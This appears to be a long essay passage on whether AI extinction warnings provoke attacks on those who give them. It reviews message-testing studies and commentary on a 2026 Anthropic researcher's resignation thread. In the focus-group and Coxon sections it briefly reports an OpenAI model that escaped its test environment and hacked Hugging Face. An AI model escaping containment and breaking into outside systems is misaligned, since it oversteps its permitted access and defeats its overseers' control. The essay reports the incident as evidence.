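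Readers found the fear article less credible, which partly offset its effect on perceived risk. Finding a message less credible is close to derogating it, so the result fits the idea that people dismiss a warning that offers no remedy. It also fits a simpler explanation, that an article about a danger seems one-sided if it leaves out what anyone is doing about it. Roniger wrote the articles herself, one for each emotional tone, so they may have differed in more than tone.

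She also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support for this. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the articles could be due to chance. With about 300 people in each group, she had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations, so she could have missed a smaller one. The hope article seems to have worked partly because its readers thought regulation would be more effective. Fear also helped, since more frightened people supported regulation more.

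The fear article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most, and people who felt hopeful were less supportive of a pause. Someone who has just read that researchers are making progress has less reason to want them to stop.

The hope article's remedy differs from a tetanus injection. Learning about the injection gives a gardener no reason to think tetanus is less deadly. But if people are working on ways to control AI, extinction is less likely, so a reader who lowers her estimate of the risk may be reasoning correctly rather than calming herself down. Any experiment that adds a remedy to an extinction warning has to account for this possibility. Roniger advised caution about her own results because she had tested many things without firm hypotheses.

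### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. If they are right, their complaint is more than a defensive reaction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines, with a few lines of text, about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

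The third experiment, in June 2024, repeated questions from the first two. These are the effects of the catastrophic headlines, in points on each scale, compared with no headlines:

| Belief | First test | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophic harm (1 to 5) | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.11 |

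If the headlines distracted people, the figures in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, and that effect disappeared in the repeat. After correcting for the number of tests, only the two figures in the first row and the 0.18 were statistically significant.

The extinction warnings did not backfire on average, though they moved people by only about a quarter of a point. Participants thought catastrophic outcomes were less likely than immediate harms but would have about as much impact. In Witte's terms, they doubted their susceptibility more than the severity of the threat. Her model predicts that such people will mostly ignore a warning rather than attack it. The experiments can't test that prediction, because Hoes and Gilardi did not vary the remedy or ask what people thought of the warnings' sources.

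Extinction warnings could still distract institutions from AI's present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people can worry about both kinds of harm while extinction warnings change what governments fund or regulate.

### Last of six themes

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, in a survey of 1,063 Americans. They used maximum difference scaling: each person answered 15 questions, and in each one saw four messages and picked the best and the worst. People saw each message three or four times on average. The best message was the one that would do most to get them to act, for instance by signing a petition or writing to a politician.

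Messages about jobs ranked first, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method only ranks the 18 messages against one another, so it doesn't show how many people any of them would persuade to write to Congress. A low rank also doesn't mean that people derogated the message. A father might pick the extinction message as the worst of four because he thinks it is nonsense, or because he believes it but worries more about his daughter's chatbot. No comparison paired a warning that offered a remedy with the same warning without one.

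A British trial measured willingness to act more directly. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI in March 2026. On an index of how far each harm moved people to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The top score is exactly 100, so this index is probably relative too, and the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

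Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This fits poorly with Witte's view that angry protests are a form of fear control. It may also help explain why extinction warnings did badly, if readers found it easier to be angry about a data centre that raises their electricity bill than about a machine nobody has built.

The post also suggests that extinction leaves people feeling powerless, because the story has no survivors and gives the reader no role. This is close to the idea that low efficacy is the problem, but comparing different harms can't test that idea. The lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, describes experiments that compare harms such as job losses, surveillance and AI warfare. The lab planned to measure people's intentions and actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign, not their opinion of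 whoever gave the warning.

Message testing can itself damage that opinion. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng discusses what appears to be the same trial. He deeply disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction but respects their honesty. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. A campaigner who switches from extinction to electricity bills because the bills test better may persuade more people, but also gives critics like Ng a reason to question her motives.

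### Fear of death or lack of evidence?

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction warnings do badly in tests partly because people avoid reminders of their own death. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and their worldview. On this account, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches people's attention but then makes them defensive, so they dismiss it. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI.

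Some of Trippenbach and colleagues' own evidence counts against this explanation. Messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues also say that the film *The Day After* influenced opinion on nuclear weapons because viewers remembered Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War, although the studies Fiske reviewed found no such change in opinion. If memory explains the film's influence, people can face the idea of mass death when they have seen something like it before, and the difficulty with AI is that it has no precedent.

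They also note that early warnings moved people in the AI safety community to act, and suggest that these people are unusually able to engage with reminders of death. Another possibility is that many of them had skills they could use to work on the problem, so they had a way to respond that most readers lack. The extended parallel process model would predict this difference without assuming that these people cope unusually well with death. They may also have found the arguments more convincing.

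Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) allows a useful comparison because the research firm changed its evidence for the danger between two rounds of focus groups. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. Engagious ran the groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

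The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of this incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like fearmongering in the first round now seemed plausible.

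If reminders of death had caused the rejection, a more vivid danger should have made it worse, or at least not removed it. A missing remedy is also unlikely to explain the first round, because participants supported six government policies, such as safety tests and a way to switch off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So they could like the remedies and still dismiss the threat. Solution aversion doesn't explain this either, except perhaps among conservatives who disliked "more regulation" in general.

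Participants also heard a script in favour of AI, and did not believe many of its claims about rapid improvements in health, food production and the economy. Fear control does not explain this disbelief, because these claims were not frightening. Participants seem to have doubted extravagant claims about AI whether the claims were frightening or pleasant.

The Bovens and Hartmann model of trust, which Collins and colleagues used, shows how an incident could make a speaker sound less like a scaremonger. Suppose a listener thinks that a speaker is 50% likely to be reliable and that AI is 5% likely to cause a catastrophe. After the speaker warns of one, the listener's estimate that he is reliable falls to

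(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 / 2) = 0.09

If the listener had first heard about an incident that raised the 5% to 30%, the estimate would fall only to 38%. In that case she trusts the speaker more because the claim is less surprising, not because anyone has relieved her fear.

The focus groups are still weak evidence. Engagious does not give any scores or say how many people took part, and it changed the script in several ways. It removed three executives whom conservatives may have distrusted, dropped a line about AI making people dumber, and openly acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped, though Engagious attributes most of the effect to the incident. People can also support a policy without expecting it to work. Some liberals thought that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

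### An audience that chose to come

Most people in these tests read a few lines or listened to a script, but in March 2026 an audience at Harvard heard Soares present the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in person. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for 35 minutes and from the audience for 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of anonymous surveys taken before and after the event.

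The 89 people who completed both surveys estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody outside the companies does much to restrain them. Most (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%.

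Those who knew least about the subject changed most. The table leaves out one person who had never heard of it.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

None of the 15 relative newcomers lowered their estimates, which is evidence against the idea that stark warnings usually provoke denial. But people who go to an evening lecture about human extinction have already shown that they don't avoid the subject. Even before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement.

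The survey could also have missed the people most hostile to the talk. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. Some may have forgotten the second or had to leave, but anyone who walked out in disgust would also be in this group. The study had no control group, the speaker was one of its two authors, and people who had just heard him may have felt some pressure to agree. Kestin and Soares also did not ask attendees what they thought they could do about the danger, or whether they found Soares honest and competent.

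### The missing experiment

Trust in the people who give extinction warnings is still largely unmeasured. Roniger asked how credible people found an article. *Paper Summary* reports that American and Dutch audiences generally trust mainstream media more than YouTube channels. Neither result shows whether leaving out a remedy makes people think a scientist is lying or wants attention.

Researchers could have participants read an interview in which an invented computer scientist warns that AI could kill all humans. For half of the readers, she then recommends an action. For the other half, she talks about her career for the same number of words. Half of each group would also read about a real incident, such as the Hugging Face break-in. The researchers could then measure how the lack of a remedy and the lack of evidence each affect readers' reactions.

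The action has to be credible, which is difficult for the same reasons that campaigners can't easily promise much. One option is to recruit readers in the district of a politician who has publicly agreed to support a treaty if 200 constituents write to her. The scientist can then truthfully say what a letter would help to achieve. The researchers would need to check that this raises readers' confidence that both the letter and the treaty would work, because otherwise they would not have tested the effect of a remedy.

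They would ask four sets of questions:

- Before the interview, how likely do readers think it is that AI will cause extinction, if nobody restrains the companies? (The condition comes from the Harvard survey. It would allow the researchers to ask again afterwards without readers lowering their answer merely because the scientist has mentioned a treaty.)
- Straight after the warning, and before the scientist mentions an action, how frightened are they?
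- After the whole interview, do they think a treaty would work, that governments would agree to one, and that their own letter would help?
- Is the scientist competent, is she honest, does she want money or attention, and is she exaggerating?

The last questions need separate scores because a reader may think a scientist with a plan is more competent but also suspect her of being an activist.

The invented percentages below are for readers who say that the scientist is dishonest or wants attention. One column assumes that fear control causes these attacks, and the other assumes that disbelief does.

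| Interview | Fear control | Disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | 40% | 40% |
| With an action | 25% | 40% |
| With an incident | 45% | 25% |
| With both | 25% | 25% |

If fear control explains the attacks on the scientist, the incident makes the danger seem more real, so readers who see no remedy attack her slightly more. Most of these attackers should be people the warning frightened. If disbelief explains the attacks, the incident makes her claim easier to accept, and the action makes no difference. Most of the attackers should then be people who thought extinction very unlikely before reading the interview and were never much afraid.

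If the action reduced the attacks from 40% to 25%, about 150 readers per version would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a fall from 40% to 35%, they would need nearly 1,500 per version, or about 5,900 in all. A sample that large is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for their third experiment alone.

If the action made no difference, defenders of the model could object that a letter does too little to prevent extinction. The researchers should therefore decide in advance how much readers' confidence must rise for the test to count. The result also might not apply to the best-known critics, because most readers in such an experiment would have thought little about the subject, while someone like Ng has known the arguments for years and has a public position to defend.

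## Are attacks on people who warn of AI extinction a response to fear?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He warned that the people who build AI think it could kill everyone. Two days later, his post had over 150 million views, according to the Fortune commentary *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). Two American senators and the singer Sheryl Crow took the danger seriously, while other people called Coxon vague, inexperienced or useful to the industry he had criticised. He had given the general public no way to act on his warning, so if people attack those who describe a threat without offering a remedy, we would expect them to attack him.

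### Coxon's claims and his request

Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, reproduces the whole thread. Coxon makes three claims in it, which need different evidence:

- The people who build AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.
- The danger is real, because AI systems will soon be superhuman and able to acquire power and resources.
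- OpenAI and Anthropic are not acting responsibly, because they are racing towards AI that improves itself.

There is good evidence that Coxon and his colleagues believe what he says they do. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon had described their beliefs correctly, and put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, two more of the company's safety researchers also backed Coxon's account. The Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed Coxon told PBS News Hour that they could easily have distanced themselves from him. Their support is much weaker evidence that the beliefs are correct, because colleagues at one company can sincerely share a mistake.

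Coxon was more measured in interviews. According to Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he said that today's AI does not threaten civilisation, and that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and was not currently cutting corners. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that neither company is acting responsibly, unless he thinks that taking part in the race is itself irresponsible, as the thread suggests. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

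His only direct request was to researchers at AI companies. He urged them to think about what the next few years would be like, and to "call for different conditions" instead of carrying on because someone else would do the work anyway. He also wrote that he was optimistic about coordination, because he thought American companies had become more likely to agree to slow down since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. In an interview with WIRED, he suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic start by restricting AI that improves itself, perhaps followed by international agreements.

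Coxon did offer a remedy, but like the pause letter's, it was for other people to carry out. Readers of the thread would learn that companies could agree to slow down, but not how they themselves could make companies do it. Forlini reports that it was other people on social media who told readers to call their legislators.

### Disputing the claim

Forlini mainly complains that Coxon offered no proof and no specific examples that the public or regulators could act on. He published no emails or screenshots and named no leader who should step down. She quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon had revealed no wrongdoing by either company.

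Coxon would probably agree with Krietzberg. In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, The Bhutanese's reprint of a TIME interview, Coxon says that no single breakthrough made him leave. Someone with no particular misconduct to report can't produce documents that prove any. The demand for documents also fits some of his claims better than others, since an internal email might show that a manager ignored a safety problem but not that a machine nobody has built yet would kill everyone.

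People can think a warning is wrong without thinking less of the person who gave it. In a post on 10 September, for example, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI companies, rejected the forecast but objected to attacks on Coxon's character.

In his Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the framing is more of a problem than any particular probability. He thinks the industry has drawn on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and persuaded the public that only a few brilliant men understand the technology, and that journalists then assume the people who make AI know best. If Ball is right, we should give less weight to a researcher's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction, but he would need a separate argument to show that the true probability is lower.

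### Attacking his competence

Ball calls Coxon a junior researcher and describes him and Hubinger as "mere foot soldiers". He admits that this isn't true of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Coxon's junior status is therefore a reason not to rely on him alone, but it does little to show that he is wrong.

Other critics focused on how long he had been in the job. Kat Tenbarge, an independent journalist, wrote that he had reportedly worked at Anthropic for "about six weeks (or at most a few months)". Coxon told Axios it was four months. Gizmodo also mentions his short time there, but adds that he had joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on major projects such as GPT-4o. A reader who knew only about the six weeks would badly underestimate his experience. His short stay is a fair reason to doubt his claims about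 Anthropic's culture, but hardly a reason to doubt his views on where the technology is going.

### Attacking his motives

The most common charge was that talk of extinction is good for business. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many saw Hubinger's reply as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" by Anthropic, weeks before a share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion. Tenbarge's *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026) calls such proclamations a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation.

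Coxon had expected this. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in the thread. The next day he told Axios that he had resigned two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". (Forlini writes that he gave up his shares in Anthropic, but he had only given up the chance to receive them.) Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that he still has equity in OpenAI, so he could still profit if talk of doom raises the value of every AI company. But his warnings would be an odd way to promote OpenAI, since he said publicly that the company was gambling with people's lives and that governments or companies might have to temporarily halt its main line of work.

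*AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes a more careful version of the argument. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks that investors will pay enormous sums only for an enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end civilisation. He grants that the risks may be real, and describes the warnings as part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". Because his claim is about the effect of the warnings, Coxon can't answer it by showing that he is sincere. Ball also suspects that the technology companies have come to believe their own myth. Neither Serazio nor Ball is calling Coxon a liar, though a hurried reader could easily think so.

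Whether warnings of extinction help AI companies is a separate question. Serazio's point about investors is plausible, but the warnings also hurt the industry by making legislators want to ban its product, which few companies would risk for the sake of advertising. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, and within two days of Coxon's post a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty.

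On 24 September, Pirate Wires, an online publication about technology and politics, alleged more specifically that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent advocates of AI safety, had been booking Jacob Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. One source also alleged that the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, copied the post to the conservative forum Free Republic. In the copied post, Pirate Wires names none of its sources and includes no response from Coxon except his earlier denial.

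If the allegation is true, it matters mainly because of that denial. Hiring a publicist shows that someone wants attention, and Coxon had never hidden that he wanted it, having given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted the thread. A false denial would be a reason to trust him less on matters that outsiders can't check, such as what his colleagues say in private, but it would not affect the public statements by Hubinger and Hinton. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), had also written about publicity in a 15 September post on a media playbook.

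### Were the critics afraid?

Fear control begins with fear, so a critic who never took the danger seriously should have ignored the thread. Nobody surveyed these critics about how tense or nervous they felt when they read it, and their writing contains few clues. Tenbarge told her readers they didn't need to panic, and in the same newsletter described her trip to a friend's wedding in Brazil. Ball wrote about "frenzied debate" in a tone of weary amusement. But someone who had dealt with her fear by dismissing the warning might sound just as relaxed. Both writers also had time to calm down, since Tenbarge's article appeared four days later and Ball's a month later.

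Forlini comes closest to the reader Witte had in mind. She writes that posts like Coxon's leave the public unsettled, anxious and unsure what to do, or at least that this is how she feels. Her headline complains that he failed to explain what people should do. On Witte's account, a frightened person without a remedy would deny the danger or reject the message. Forlini instead calls the issue "incredibly serious", praises Coxon for forgoing his equity, and disagrees with critics who think he did more harm than good. She still believes the warning, and her criticism that it is hard to act on is one a calm person could also make.

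Other people believed Coxon and got angry at the companies. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport treats Hubinger's reply as a threat by the people building the technology. He is like the resident who is furious with the company that runs the reactor, and his anger depends on believing the warning.

Politicians have more power to act than most people, so the model predicts they will turn to danger control. Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and both he and Bernie Sanders treated it as real. But Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI, so his response may have had more to do with his earlier views than with his ability to act.

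Several critics brought up fear, but attributed it to the people who believed Coxon. Lorenz expected him to increase public anxiety, which would lead to "terrible policy". The software engineer Bryan Cantrill called his reply *The contagion of fear* (Willison, 2026). Coxon's supporters can say that his critics are too frightened to accept the danger, but the critics can also blame fear for how his supporters judge it. Unless someone measures this fear, neither side has much reason to accept the other's explanation.

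### What the critics already thought

A better clue is whether the critics held the same view before September. Marcus did. Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page lists a February 2025 column with "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI" in its title. Scaling, or training larger models on more data and computing power, has been the AI companies' main strategy. Someone who thinks it doesn't lead to AGI has an obvious reason to doubt that AI will kill everyone by 2030, whether or not the idea frightens him.

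Goertzel had rejected the argument for AI extinction risk 16 years before Coxon's thread, so the thread can't have caused him to. Shapira, who debated him about AI risk, lists a 2010 post by Goertzel called *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (the Singularity Institute is MIRI's former name). Goertzel also wrote a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In principle, he could have been frightened by the idea in 2010 and have defended himself against it ever since, but nothing in this record suggests that, and disbelief is a simpler explanation.

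Both men also have something at stake. Goertzel leads the SingularityNET Foundation and TrueAGI, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, and has worked towards AGI for much of his career. If Coxon is right, that work may be dangerous, so Goertzel could be defending his self-image as well as his organisations. Marcus would have to admit he was wrong about the companies' prospects if Coxon is right. The other critics have less at stake. Serazio researches how companies sell technology, and he saw the warning as a sales pitch. Tenbarge charges readers for the full article in which she accuses billionaires of profiting from panic. These stakes are no better a reason to dismiss the critics than Coxon's OpenAI equity is to dismiss him.

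If people were mainly defending their self-image, we would expect the angriest replies to come from researchers at AI companies, since Coxon accused them of gambling with everyone's lives. But three of his former colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he said. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because offended researchers may have kept quiet. Coxon had also given Anthropic's staff a fairly honourable excuse by saying they felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

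Dislike of the remedy may also have contributed. Lorenz worried about bad policy, and Pirate Wires justified its interest in Coxon's publicity by pointing out that the panic was shaping how the United States regulates AI. But people who think the danger is imaginary will naturally oppose costly measures against it, so their opposition may result from their disbelief rather than cause it. Not all the critics opposed regulation, either. Tenbarge wants the public to pay more attention to pollution, disinformation and fake nude images from AI, all of which a government could regulate.

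The critics show little sign of reactance to being ordered around, because Coxon hardly told the public to do anything. They may have felt pressed to accept his conclusion, but none of them complains about that. Their complaints are mostly about evidence, authority and money.

### Ordinary listeners

Professional commentators are a poor sample for testing a theory about audiences. They write about a claim because it is their job, and editors are more likely to publish someone with a definite opinion. Witte's theory is about people like Forlini's friend, who reports on local arts and culture. In a group chat of reporters, none of whom cover technology, the friend asked Forlini for her thoughts on "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". The friend seems to have accepted that there was a threat and looked for a remedy, as So's extension of the model predicts a monitor would.

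Tenbarge's readers may have been doing something similar. After she shared a sceptical thread about Coxon on Instagram, she received "a flood of messages from anxious folks", and questions from people who couldn't see why an industry would say it might cause human extinction. If the anxious readers wanted reassurance, Tenbarge gave them a respectable reason to stop worrying, as Emma did for Alice. This is the best hint of fear control in the episode, but it is only a hint, because these people already followed a critic of the industry and Tenbarge does not report whether they then attacked Coxon, wrote to a politician or just felt better.

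Weariness could also lead people to dismiss Coxon. The writer Andrew Doyle thinks it is all too easy to write off his warning as doom-mongering, because the public has grown jaded after so many alarms about the climate. This would fit De Graaf's survey, in which people tired of climate messages seemed to be annoyed by them. However, Doyle was only predicting how people would react.

The polls that Lichtenberg cites can't settle the matter, because they are about data centres, and the public had formed its opinion of those before Coxon resigned. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. These views help explain why so many people were ready to believe an insider who accused AI companies of recklessness. They could also explain why some people suspected him, since a person who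 distrusts the industry may distrust anyone who has worked in it.

To learn how the public judged Coxon, a pollster would need much the same questions as those used in the experiment with the invented computer scientist. Interviewing the same people before and after 8 September would help, because the earlier interviews would show who already thought extinction implausible.

The pollster would also need to know where people got their opinions. Lichtenberg attributes the spread of Coxon's warning to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. The charge that the warning was a marketing stunt could have spread in the same way. Someone who repeats that charge may have heard it from a friend and never been afraid.

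### The letter and the statement of 2023

One case can't show whether people would have attacked Coxon less if he had made a clearer request. The two big warnings of 2023 seem to offer a comparison, because the pause letter in March made a specific request and the one-sentence statement in May did not. If the lack of a specific request provokes attacks, the statement should have had the worse reception.

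Critics attacked the letter even though it made a clear request. Four researchers who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, including Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, accused the signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype" and of neglecting the harm that AI was already doing. Others suspected Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, of wanting time to catch up with OpenAI. The request gave critics more to object to. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and Bill Gates doubted that a pause by one group would solve anything.

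The statement drew similar charges, this time against the heads of three AI companies who had signed it. Critics suspected them of advertising their products or trying to shape regulation in their own favor. Mitchell argues that talk of AI ending the world helps the companies that promote it, and Serazio and Ball made the argument again in 2026.

The public seems to have liked both the letter and the statement. YouGov found in April 2023 that 69% of American adults supported a six-month pause, and another poll found that 70% of voters agreed with the statement. The figures come from different questions put to different groups, so their closeness may be a coincidence. They also measure agreement with a proposal, and a person can support a pause while thinking that Musk signed the letter for selfish reasons.

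Suppose that someone counted all the attacks and found that the statement had received more. The missing request would be only one possible reason, because the two warnings differ in many other ways:

| Difference | How it could affect the reception |
|---|---|
| A pause would have cost AI companies money | People in the industry had more reason to attack the letter |
| Heads of AI companies signed the statement | Critics had more reason to suspect a marketing campaign |
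| The statement is explicitly about extinction | More people may have found it implausible |
| The letter is much longer | Critics had more sentences to object to |
| The statement came two months later | Critics had their arguments ready, but readers were also more used to the idea |

Some of these differences would make the letter look worse and others the statement, and nobody knows how large the effects are.

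The comparison would be weak even without them. If requests had no effect on hostility, one of the two warnings would still probably have received more attacks than the other, and there would be an even chance that it was the statement. Suppose a reader initially thinks it 20% likely that missing requests provoke attacks, and is sure that if they do, the statement would come off worse. On learning that it did, she should raise her estimate to

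0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

If she also thinks the company heads' signatures alone made this outcome 80% likely, the 0.5 becomes 0.8 and her estimate rises only to 24%.

Counting attacks is also misleading when one warning reaches far more people than another. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with one by Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". Sharma's post had about a million views in its first two days. If one view in 100,000 led to a public attack, Sharma would receive 10 attacks and Coxon, with 150 million views, would receive 1,500. Coxon would seem to have provoked far more hostility, even though both audiences attacked at the same rate.

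The most serious problem is that the public could carry out neither the letter's request nor Coxon's. Readers might have felt as helpless after the letter in March as after the statement in May, so the two cases barely differ in the belief the theory is about, which is whether people think they themselves can do anything.
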